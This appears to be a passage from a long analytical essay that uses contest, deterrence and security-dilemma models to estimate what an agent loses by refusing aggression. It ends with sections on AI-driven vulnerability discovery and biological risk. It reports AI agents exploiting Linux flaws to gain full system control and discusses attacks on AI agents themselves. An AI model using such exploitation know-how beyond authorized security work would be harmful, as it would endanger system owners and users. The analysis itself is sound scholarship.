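For any decisiveness of 1 or more, uncertainty reduces the necessary defense by half at most, so the cost ratio still matters more. Below 1, the first small effort always brings a large return, so raiding is worthwhile however strong the defenses are. With m at 0.5 and a defense of 5, a raider that spends 9 takes about 23% of the holding. The owner will not lose everything, but it cannot stop the raids. A restrained agent therefore loses a moderate amount even at a high cost ratio, because it suffers raids and makes none. Medieval borderlands may have been something like this, with cattle stolen every winter while the border stayed in place.

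The steep return to the first unit of effort also means that disarmament cannot last in Tullock's version. If neither side has any weapons, each gets half. But if one side then buys a single spear, its share jumps from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer regarded this as a serious flaw, since peace and surrender do sometimes occur. He proposed making success depend on the difference between the two efforts instead:

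side 1's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where k plays the part of decisiveness. A side with no weapons now keeps something. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to both sides, neither gains by arming, and each keeps 50. Peace at zero arms breaks down if either number is larger. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited an open battlefield where everyone can see what is going on. The difference version fits better where the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

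He also worked through a case in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 and gets 93% of it. The other side does best by spending nothing and taking the remaining 7%. It gets the smaller share because it values the prize less, not because it has a principle against aggression. An agent that wants a good life for its members may lose to a power-maximizer for the same reason, and if so we should not count the loss as part of the cost of restraint.

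### Measuring the loss

Contest functions take the prize as given. In Hirshleifer's "guns and butter" models, agents must also produce the things they fight over. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* sets out the simplest version in full. Two agents divide their resources between production and weapons. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each takes a share equal to its share of the weapons. If both start with 100, each puts 50 into weapons and ends with an income of 50.

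When nobody can secure what they make, unequal agents also end up with equal incomes, as long as the richer one has at most three times the poorer one's resources. If they have 150 and 50, each still spends 50 on weapons and receives 50, so the poorer agent produces nothing and lives off the richer one. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power and gave the example of poor nomads who preyed successfully on wealthy cities.

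In this version, the same weapons both seize and protect. With a small change, the model can show what an agent loses by refusing to seize. Let both agents start with 100. The restrained agent spends D on defending its own output and never touches the other's. The aggressor spends A on attacking and needs no defenses. With a decisiveness of 1, their incomes are

restrained agent: (100 − D) × rD / (rD + A)

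aggressor: (100 − A) + (100 − D) × A / (rD + A)

If each agent chooses the best reply to the other, the restrained agent's income is 100 / √(1 + 4/r). Two aggressors would split the total equally, so the cost of restraint is 50% minus the restrained agent's share.

| Cost ratio | Restrained agent's income | Aggressor's income | Restrained agent's share | Cost of restraint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
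| 20 | 91 | 100 | 48% | 2 |
| 2 | 58 | 106 | 35% | 15 |
| 1 | 45 | 111 | 29% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 117 | 22% | 28 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 131 | 11% | 39 |

A restrained agent loses steadily more as attack gets easier, with no sudden collapse at r = 1. At that ratio it gets 45, about a tenth less than the 50 each of two aggressors received in the common-pool version. Its share of the total falls much more, from 50% to 29%, because its rival has no attack to fear and can put more into production. The loss is therefore small for an agent that cares about its standard of living, but an agent that cares about its influence over the long-run future loses about two fifths of that influence.

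These figures are for a single round. If both agents reinvest what they earn, even the small gap in the top row will widen over time, unless the restrained agent finds a way to close it.

An agent can build defenses first and let the rival see them. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications and looked for conditions in which agents buy only fortifications, which they called a nonaggressive equilibrium. Property is then completely secure even though no state protects it, and the agents leave one another alone without needing a principle against aggression.

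The model above has the same feature if the restrained agent builds first. Whenever r is at least 1, the agent does best to build just enough defense that the first unit of attack would gain the attacker no more than it uses. When r is 20, this takes 4.8 units and leaves the agent with 95; when r is 2, it takes 33 and leaves 67. When r is below 1, the agent does better to accept some losses than to deter attack completely. This matches the threshold model, in which the agent had enough resources to defend itself only if r was at least s.

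A small loss remains even here. If the rival knows the restrained agent will never attack, it can do without fortifications and keep its whole 100, while the restrained agent keeps 95, or just under 49% of the total. At a cost ratio of 2, the restrained agent's share is 40%. The rival loses this advantage if others might attack it, or if it isn't quite sure the commitment will hold.

### Whether anarchy lasts

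Two agents may keep roughly equal shares for a while and still end up with one ruling the other. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer argued that such a system can be orderly, but that it lasts only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and incomes must stay above the minimum participants need to survive.

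Decisiveness (m) affects whether a small advantage grows or shrinks. Suppose two agents fight over everything they own in each round, and each always spends the same fraction of its resources on fighting. If one starts with 10% more than the other and m is 3, the ratio of their resources goes from 1.1 to 1.33 after one round, then to 2.4, then to 13. If m is 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05, then to 1.02. In this example, the advantage grows only if m is above 1. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) places the breaking point above 1 in Hirshleifer's own model, where agents choose how much to fight.

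Under high decisiveness, a restrained agent can do badly even if it starts level with its rival and never loses a major battle. If the rival gets slightly ahead by taking something from a third party, the restrained agent may never catch up. High decisiveness matters much less if a high cost ratio prevents the first conquest.

Anarchy can break down into a hierarchy, with one agent in charge. Tullock expected something similar, according to Powell and Stringham (2009) in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*. He thought people with a comparative advantage in force would overpower the weak and impose a government, which might then leave everyone better off by suppressing other violence. Anarchy can also break down into what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which agents stop holding territory altogether. In a later chapter of the same name, Hirshleifer gave the example of fish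 in the open sea, which do not defend territories because their food keeps moving. An agent there loses nothing by refusing conquest, because there is nothing to conquer, but it may still lose a race for the food.

Hausken found that Hirshleifer's result depends on treating each side as a single actor. If each side is a group that shares the spoils, each member has a reason to leave the fighting to others, and production and fighting can continue together even when decisiveness is high. That may be reassuring about tribes and nations, but it would not apply to a tightly unified civilization or a machine with one set of aims.

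### What a known commitment is worth

In most of these models, agents arm because they cannot trust one another. In *Self-Containment*, Adam and Sekeris (2010) reviewed the guns-and-butter literature and found two main ways in which earlier models had produced peace. Either war destroyed part of what the sides were fighting over (a low s in the notation used here), or fighting methods were so poor that attacking even an unarmed neighbor was unprofitable (a very high r). Otherwise, an unarmed agent is an easy target, but an agent that arms to deter attack is tempted to use its weapons on anyone who has armed less.

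A non-aggression principle removes that temptation, if others can tell that the agent holds it. Adam and Sekeris looked for an institution that might have a similar effect. In their model, one official decides whether to buy weapons, and another decides whether to attack without knowing for certain what the first has bought. The second official is reluctant to start a war because the country may be unarmed. Neighboring countries know this, so they can sometimes do without weapons too.

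Adam and Sekeris tested the idea on disputes between states from 1975 to 2001, treating the two decisions as combined if the head of state or defense minister was a military officer. Pairs of states with one such government were 80% more likely to have a militarized dispute than pairs with none, and pairs with two were 136% more likely. The comparison cannot show that dividing the decisions caused the difference. Countries in dangerous regions may be more likely to put officers in charge, and officers may be more willing to fight for other reasons, although they reported that their results held when they checked for that kind of personal bias.

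Giving up an option can also help in a contest that the side with the higher effort always wins. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies such contests when neither side can recover its effort and the efforts can change what the prize is worth. In some cases, a player gains by committing to a handicap, because the benefit from changing the opponent's behavior exceeds the direct loss. A peaceful agent cannot rely on being in such a case, but the result shows that having fewer options does not always lead to a worse outcome when the total payoff is not fixed.

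Jackson and Morelli were less optimistic about peace, though some countries in their model still choose restraint. They found that when the costs of war are moderate, countries fall into three groups. Hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack. Doves arm lightly, never attack and are sometimes attacked. A middle group arms enough to deter the hawks, but not at the level that would best exploit the doves. All three groups must be present. If every country armed just enough to keep the peace, one could safely save a little by arming less, and others would do the same until attack became worthwhile.

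Jackson and Morelli call the middle group "deterrents", and an agent with a non-aggression principle would benefit from joining it. Many critics of the principle assume its holders are doves, who would lose much more by following it. The model assumes that both countries arm at the same time. Jackson and Morelli contrasted it with Robert Powell's 1993 model, in which countries take turns and each can respond to the other's buildup. That model ends in a stalemate and lasting peace. An agent that relies on deterrence therefore has good reason to watch its rivals closely and keep the ability to respond.

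### Whether conquest pays

The share of value that survives conquest matters as much as the cost ratio. At a ratio of 2, a holding worth 100 needs 50 spent on defense if a conqueror can use all of it, but only 10 if a conqueror can use a fifth of it. Many people have argued that modern economies are close to worthless to a conqueror, since their wealth depends on skilled people who can refuse to work.

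The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He examined Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule over Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror can exploit an industrial society profitably. Modern societies produce much more than their people need to live on, and their railroads, factories and police records help an occupier control them. Most people will go on working if the alternative is hunger or prison.

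In occupied France, the most striking case, Germany took roughly a third of French output in an average year, by most estimates, and a good deal more in 1943. The French administration helped by collecting the taxes and paying the bills. In the Ruhr, miners and railroad workers at first refused to cooperate, and the German government printed money to support them. Their resistance ended in September 1923, after the currency had collapsed, and coal began to flow to the occupiers.

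Other episodes were less profitable. During the First World War, much of Belgium's industry stood idle, and the Germans resorted to dismantling factories and deporting workers. The Soviet Union took heavy reparations from East Germany until the end of 1953, but by the 1970s it was selling oil to its satellites below the world price to keep their governments stable.

The French figure also overstates what a lasting conquest would yield. Germany was using up French machines, livestock and railroad cars without replacing them, and French output in 1944 was about half its prewar level. As output shrank, a third of it might equal only a fifth of what France had produced before the war. These figures also leave out the expense of the war.

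Stephen Brooks (1999) objected that Liberman's cases come from an earlier kind of economy. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, he argued that companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror might capture a factory without its suppliers, designs or customers. Investors would also avoid a conquered country. Liberman's argument from coercion still partly applies, because engineers also need to eat, but it is much easier to check whether a miner has filled a coal cart than whether a programmer is doing her best.

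If s is between a fifth and a third, a holding worth 100 needs a defense of 10 to 17 at a cost ratio of 2. At a ratio of 0.5 it needs 40 to 67, a heavy but bearable burden. The difficulty of exploiting people may thus protect a peaceful country even where attack is cheap. It does not protect an asteroid, because a conqueror that wants only metal and sunlight, and brings its own machines, does not need anyone's cooperation. For such a holding, s may be close to one.

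## First strikes: fear, preemption and prevention

If neighbors fear a holding's owner, they may attack it even if no conqueror could use it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

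### When a fearful agent strikes

Suppose two agents must each decide whether to strike, without seeing what the other decides. One agent's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 10 | 0 |
| Agent strikes | 8 | 4 |

This agent would strike only out of fear, since it values peace at 10 and a successful strike at 8. If the rival strikes with probability q, waiting has an expected value of 10(1 − q) and striking has an expected value of 8(1 − q) + 4q, so striking is better when q is above one third.

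Schelling gave a general rule for such cases. The agent loses 2 by striking a rival who would have waited, and 4 by waiting for a rival who strikes. It should strike if the odds of an attack are higher than 2 to 4, which is a chance of one third. If the agent could better withstand a rival's first strike, so that its lowest payoff was 3 instead of 0, it would lose only 1 by waiting mistakenly, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. If that payoff were 4, it would lose nothing by waiting and would never strike out of fear.

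Suppose the agent promises never to strike first, and its rival believes it. A rival with the same payoffs gets 10 by waiting and 8 by striking, so it waits, and both get 10. If each had expected the other to strike, both would have struck and got 4. But a greedy rival, who values a successful strike at 12, will strike whatever it expects the agent to do. An agent that keeps its promise then gets 0, when it could have got 4 by striking too.

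An agent rarely knows whether its rival is fearful or greedy. The next table shows an agent's average payoff when its rival is equally unsure about it. Fearful agents are assumed to stay at peace as long as the chance of meeting a greedy one is below their threshold. An agent that waits while its rival strikes gets 0 if it is "fragile" and 3 if it is "resilient".

| Chance that the rival is greedy | Fragile, free to strike | Fragile, promises not to | Resilient, free to strike | Resilient, promises not to |
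|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The fragile agent gains from the promise if the chance of greed is between one third and 60%, because fear would otherwise lead to a war that neither side wanted. Above 60%, it loses up to 4 by making the promise. The resilient agent never loses more than 1.

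### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that when both sides calculate and know the odds, small suspicions do not grow as each side thinks about the other's fears, contrary to what the story of the burglar suggests. In his example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise −0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If both chances are 20%, neither side attacks on purpose, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If either chance is above 50%, both attack at once.

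Fear can spread more gradually when neither side knows what the other wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, gave each player a cost of attacking that only that player knows. A player who attacks while the other waits gains µ, which represents greed. A player who waits while the other attacks loses d, which represents fear. Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and µ is 1. One player in ten then has a cost below 1 and is greedy enough to attack even a rival who is certain to wait. Players with costs slightly above 1 also attack, in case they are facing a greedy one. This gives players with slightly higher costs a reason to attack, and so on.

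How far the fear spreads depends on d, the harm an attack does to its victim. About 17% of players attack if d is 5, half attack if d is 9, and all attack if d is more than 10, although still only one in ten is greedy.

A believable promise not to attack stops the process at the first step, because a rival with nothing to fear attacks only if it is greedy. With d at 9, the promise cuts a player's chance of being attacked from 50% to 10%. About 86% of players would be better off making it, and most of the others are greedy.

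### When hostility deters

A player in these models has more reason to attack if it expects an attack, whereas in the game of chicken, where a fight is worse than backing down, it has less reason to. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) distinguished "coordination types", who want to match what their rival does, from "opportunists", who want to do the opposite. Suppose an opportunist values peace at 10, seizing a disputed valley at 12, losing it at 3, and a fight at −5. It will send in troops if it thinks there is less than a one in five chance that its rival is doing the same.

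A promise never to move first reduces that chance to zero, which gives an opportunist a reason to take the valley. The agent can avoid this if it is also known to fight for what it holds, which its principle allows. The opportunist would then expect −5 instead of 12.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model two players who hold shares of a territory and may each challenge the other by claiming more. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. Hostility provokes hostility when fighting does little harm and the first mover has a large advantage, as long as losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Otherwise, one player's hostility deters the other's. Baliga and Sjöström's 2016 draft gave the arrival of cannon in the 1400s as an example of a large first-mover advantage, because forts no longer offered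 much protection.

More destructive wars don't always make challenges rarer in this model. An owner who fears war more will concede more to avoid it, so a challenger can demand more. A peaceful agent may therefore face a series of seizures that are each too small to fight over. Defenses that reduce its losses in a war help by making it less willing to concede. Normally they also make a rival more afraid that the agent will challenge it, which can provoke the rival if each side answers hostility with hostility. A rival that believes the agent will never challenge anyone doesn't have this fear, so only the helpful effect remains.

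### Jervis's four worlds

Whether a rival will believe the agent depends partly on the weapons the agent needs. Jervis's article on the security dilemma describes four worlds, which differ in whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly secure |
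| Forces look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors reveal themselves |

A non-aggressor does worst where attack is easy and offensive and defensive forces look alike. It can't protect itself cheaply, and its neighbors take the weapons it buys as a sign that it is planning a war. Jervis expected states in these conditions to grow and shrink quickly, and thought a state could hardly keep its size without trying to expand. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they faced similar conditions.

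Jervis thought most of history came closest to a world where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defense has the advantage. In that world, a peaceful state can often be secure with a smaller army than its likely enemy's, and the small army is some evidence that it does not plan to attack. It also does not need to react quickly when a neighbor arms.

If attack is easy but offensive and defensive forces look different, a non-aggressor can prove its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and it gets some warning when a neighbor starts to buy offensive ones. It still has to pay for expensive defenses. Jervis thought that if the attacker's advantage is large enough, even a state that wants no new territory may strike first rather than risk defeat. The non-aggressor has ruled out striking first, so it then faces nearly the full competitive disadvantage of refusing aggression.

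Where defense is strong and states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, refusing aggression puts a state at almost no disadvantage. Jervis thought the weapons available before 1914 could have created these conditions in Europe, and that strong defenses could have made even Germany secure on both fronts.

Two countries can also face different security conditions at the same time. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough behind the Channel to ignore small wars and revolutions on the Continent, and could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria had strong powers all around it, and if it waited until an aggressor's plans were clear, it might be too late to respond. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the governments of smaller states, and British leaders rejected the idea. By Jervis's account, Austria could protect itself only by threatening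 or harming others. Restraint was therefore much less of a disadvantage for Britain than it would have been for Austria.

### Bargains that states cannot keep

War destroys things, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that states hide their strength or their willingness to fight, and have good reason to lie about both. Another is that they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon compared two states that lack this trust to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

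Suppose two equal states divide a territory, and a war would cost each of them 15% of its value. If each wins 60% of the time when it strikes first, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45% from a surprise attack, and will keep the peace only if it already has at least that much. Any division that gives each state at least 45% is therefore stable. If the first striker instead wins 70% of the time, each state needs 55%, and no division can give both that much. In general, no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two states' combined war costs.

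A non-aggression principle can make peace possible again. If one state credibly gives up attacking, only its rival still needs 55%, so the restrained state can keep up to 45%. It would have expected 35% from a war in which both attacked at once. But the restrained state is also easier to extort. If its rival threatens to attack, it can expect only 30 − 15 = 15% from defending itself, so it would be better off accepting any deal that leaves it more than that. Depending on how well it bargains, the state could gain up to 10 percentage points from the principle or lose up to 20.

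Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first gave a large advantage, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer compromises that both sides would accept.

He considered shifts in power more important. Suppose a territory yields 1 unit a year and a state values each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A declining state would lose 1.5 by fighting. Its rival has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 40% chance from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 10, minus 1.5, which is 5.5. If it waits, the stronger rival will demand a larger share from next year on. Even if the rival gives up the entire territory for the first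 year to avoid war, waiting is worth only 5.05 to the declining state.

A declining state that refuses to fight preventive wars therefore loses at least 0.45 out of 10. If the rival's chance of winning would rise to 60%, the loss is at least 2.25. Fearon emphasized that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

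The same principle can help a rising state. Suppose the territory is divided 70 to 30 in the declining state's favor, and everyone knows that the rising state will never use force or threats to change this. The declining state expects 7 from peace and has no reason to fight for 5.5. The rising state keeps 3, twice the 1.5 it could expect from a war after subtracting losses of 1.5. Without such a commitment, the rising state may have to limit its strength or let others make matching gains.

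It is hard, though, to believe a stronger neighbor that says its aims are limited. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use them to press for more, and a bloody war followed.

### The ethics of striking first

Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed how close an attack must be before a state may strike first. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". By this standard, a state may strike bombers that are about to take off, but not a factory that will build bombers next year.

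Michael Walzer found the *Caroline* standard too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He defended Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 on these grounds, though he thought Egypt probably did not intend to start a war. He rejected wars fought only to stop a rival from growing stronger.

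David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), objected mainly to the effects of a general rule allowing states to attack potential threats. Under such a rule, two rivals would each know that the other could legitimately attack. This would add to the mutual fear of attack that Schelling described. Luban allowed a narrow exception for rogue states, which he identified by their militarism, their ideology favoring violence, their record of violence, and their growing ability to carry it out.

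In a 2004 article, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued that the ban on preventive force was too strict, because waiting for an imminent attack could mean accepting a high risk of mass killing. They would let a state act earlier if it made its case to an international body beforehand and accepted an impartial review afterward, with penalties if it had misled others.

Their proposal is hard to apply without an international body to hear the case. Luban's exception does not require one, but an aggressor could easily describe its victim as a rogue. His test also relies on past behavior, which may be a poor guide to a rival that has only recently become powerful enough to attack.

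### What permission to preempt would recover

In the payoff example, a fragile agent that never strikes first gets 0 against a greedy rival, while an agent that is free to strike gets 4. If the restrained agent may preempt and always knows when an attack is coming, it can strike at the same moment as its rival and also get 4. If it gets warning only 70% of the time, it averages 2.8, which is 1.2 less than the agent that is free to strike.

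Real warnings are uncertain, so the agent also has to decide how sure it must be before striking. If a fragile agent waits when the chance of attack is 50%, it loses 1 on average compared with striking, and at 90% it loses 3.4. A resilient agent loses nothing by waiting at 50% and only 0.7 at 90%. An agent that can survive a first strike therefore loses little by following a standard as strict as the *Caroline* one, and much less than a fragile agent would.

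If the fragile agent instead allows itself to strike whenever the chance of attack is above one third, it does exactly what an agent driven only by fear would do without the rule. The rule still forbids attacks for gain, which matters if the agent is greedy, but a greedy agent could get around such a loose rule by exaggerating the threat.

Allowing the agent to preempt can bring back the fear that its promise was meant to remove. Suppose the agent's warning system gives a false alarm in 5% of crises, and the agent then strikes. A fearful rival that expects five more crises has a 77% chance of avoiding attack in all of them, so waiting is worth about 7.7, less than the 8 it would get by striking now, while the agent is idle. If the rival expected only four more crises, it would be better off waiting.

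Schelling showed how such errors can build on one another. A side that is more afraid of attack may require less evidence before it responds, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other side reason to require less evidence too. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither can easily check what evidence the other requires. In July 1914, Russia assured Germany that the Russian mobilization was not directed against Germany. But as Baliga and Sjöström recount, Germany's plans required it to defeat France before Russia was fully mobilized, so the mobilization set off a German attack on France.

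Being allowed to preempt does not help a declining state, because nobody is about to attack it. Neither the *Caroline* standard nor Walzer's would let it fight now to avoid a worse bargain later, so refusing preventive war still leaves it at a disadvantage. To avoid that disadvantage peacefully, it has to keep up with its rival's growth or find allies.

### Proving the promise

A promise not to attack helps only if rivals believe it, and a greedy agent has more reason to make one than a peaceful agent does. In the payoff example, if the rival would otherwise strike, a believed promise raises a peaceful agent's payoff from 4 to 10. It raises a greedy agent's payoff from 4 to 12, because that agent can then attack by surprise.

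Talk can still help if greedy players are rare. Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern in which the most peaceful and the most aggressive players both send a peaceful message, while those in between send a hostile one. When two players exchange peaceful messages, the truly peaceful ones wait, accepting a small risk that the other is lying. If greedy players are common, that risk is too great and talk no longer helps.

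More convincing evidence would be a sacrifice that is small for a peaceful agent but too great for a greedy one. Schelling suggested that a player might visibly weaken its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, or they cannot do business. An agent that will never launch a surprise attack loses little by giving up the ability to do so, while a greedy agent loses the main thing it wanted.

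Weapons and forces useful only at home can serve the same purpose. Jervis's examples include fixed forts and guns, nuclear land mines across invasion routes, and militias that would fight badly abroad. Russia's railroads had a different gauge from its neighbors', which made invasion harder without threatening anyone.

But an agent with a strong defense is not necessarily peaceful. Hitler also built forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once France could not enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 relied on air defenses to protect its advancing troops. And because the non-aggression principle permits counterattacks, an agent that follows it may have much the same army as one that does not.

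Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that strong defenses make reassurance harder. When defense has the advantage, every state buys defensive weapons, peaceful or not, so a state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery concluded that states can prove their motives safely only if defensive forces look different from offensive ones and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. An agent with strong defenses may have trouble proving its promise not to attack, but it has less need to. Where attack is easy, rivals would value the proof more, but the agent might have to make itself vulnerable to provide it.

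Inspections involve a similar risk. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a small country may have acquired powerful weapons, and a stronger neighbor decides whether to attack. A fearful neighbor attacks if it thinks the country is armed, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks the country is not. Suppose the fearful neighbor attacks if it puts the chance of weapons above 60%, and the greedy one if it puts the chance below 30%. A country that refuses inspections and keeps its neighbor's estimate at 45% is safe from both. If inspectors reveal the truth, one kind of neighbor or the other will attack. Saddam Hussein may have hoped for this protection when he left doubt about whether Iraq still had such weapons, but in 2003 the United States invaded anyway, with the stated aim of disarming him.

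A non-aggressor would like inspectors to confirm that it can defend itself but cannot attack, and they can do so only if the two abilities are distinguishable. Even then, they can verify only its current capabilities. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a new government could start building offensive weapons. The non-aggressor's rivals would therefore need to keep inspecting, and to know how much warning they would have if its policy changed.

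## The balance on Earth, in orbit and across the solar system

Inspectors would find software especially hard to judge, because a tool that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack. They could learn what the tool can do, but not how its owner intends to use it. *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux et développe des stratégies d'exploitation* (Claessens, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents at OpenAI that found 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The agents exploited flaws to gain full control of the system. OpenAI also prepared repairs and sent several hundred of them to Linux's developers.

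### Finding flaws and fixing them

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence that hackers, some linked to states, use AI in real attacks. Defenders use it too, and their results are easier to count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that researchers published about 100,000 new software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, while the share that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%. The security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

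The low share is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers don't publish the flaws they find and the total mostly reflects defenders' work. The number of exploited flaws is also rising. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for flaws assumes that a defender has dealt with a flaw once it finds it. Real defenders still have to repair the flaw, and repairs have fallen behind. Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started in April 2026, gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models. By early November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. Only some of these were in its public record, where VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 5,276 separate, confirmed flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*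 (Poireault, 2026) reported that developers had fixed 217 of them, or about 4%.

We can put that share into the model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if it fixes 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 60 | 24 | 59 |
| 90 | 9 | 87 |

If repairs keep up, better tools eventually favor the defender. If they don't, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker.

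The true share of repairs is probably well above 4%. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Glasswing to fix their own software, and those fixes don't appear in the public record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number on its list of fixes, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

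Much of the delay comes from people having to check the results. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. AI may shorten this step too, since OpenAI's agents supplied repairs for the flaws they found. Someone still has to install those repairs.

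Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Greig reported that they are getting better at this with AI. The model leaves out this case, in which the defender's search saves the attacker from having to do one. Owners take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported. VulnCheck's data suggest a slower pace, with half of the exploited flaws coming under attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier, according to Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*. Even that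 is a week shorter than the median time to patch.

Nobody has a reliable cost ratio for cyberattacks. Lohn notes that estimates of an attack's cost differ by a factor of a million. The best-known calculation, by Rebecca Slayton, concerns Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear facilities. According to Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, the attack cost about $300 million, while Iran spent or lost about $14 million on defense, repairs and interrupted work. The ratio is 21 to 1 in favor of defense, or higher without the repairs and lost work.

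But Stuxnet's makers had to reach one closely guarded target, while a criminal who will settle for any hospital with old software can spend far less. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side, and several depend on this difference. An attacker can choose whom to strike and when, and needs to succeed only once, but a defender designs its own network and can make an intruder get through several layers of protection. The ratio is therefore probably high for a well-run target that an attacker has to reach, and low for the weakest of a thousand targets that would suit the attacker equally well.

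A non-aggressor can search its own software for flaws with the same tools its rivals use. If they run the same programs, each fix it publishes also removes a flaw that a rival might have been saving for an attack. But it gives up theft and sabotage, and a rival that steals its designs may catch up at little expense. For most states, such intrusions are a nuisance, because hackers can't occupy territory. An agent that is itself a computer program is at greater risk, because an intruder could take control of the agent as well as its property.

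### Biological weapons

AI's effect on biological weapons is less certain. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. This does not show that the models would help. If they do, attack becomes easier for people who previously lacked the skill, while defenders still have to protect everyone.

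Defenders also respond more slowly to a new pathogen than to a software flaw. In 2020, regulators approved the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record pace. A software company can copy a patch for nothing, but someone has to make and administer each dose of vaccine. Some defenses, such as good masks and clean indoor air, work without anyone identifying the disease, and they would raise the cost ratio most if they were in place before an outbreak.

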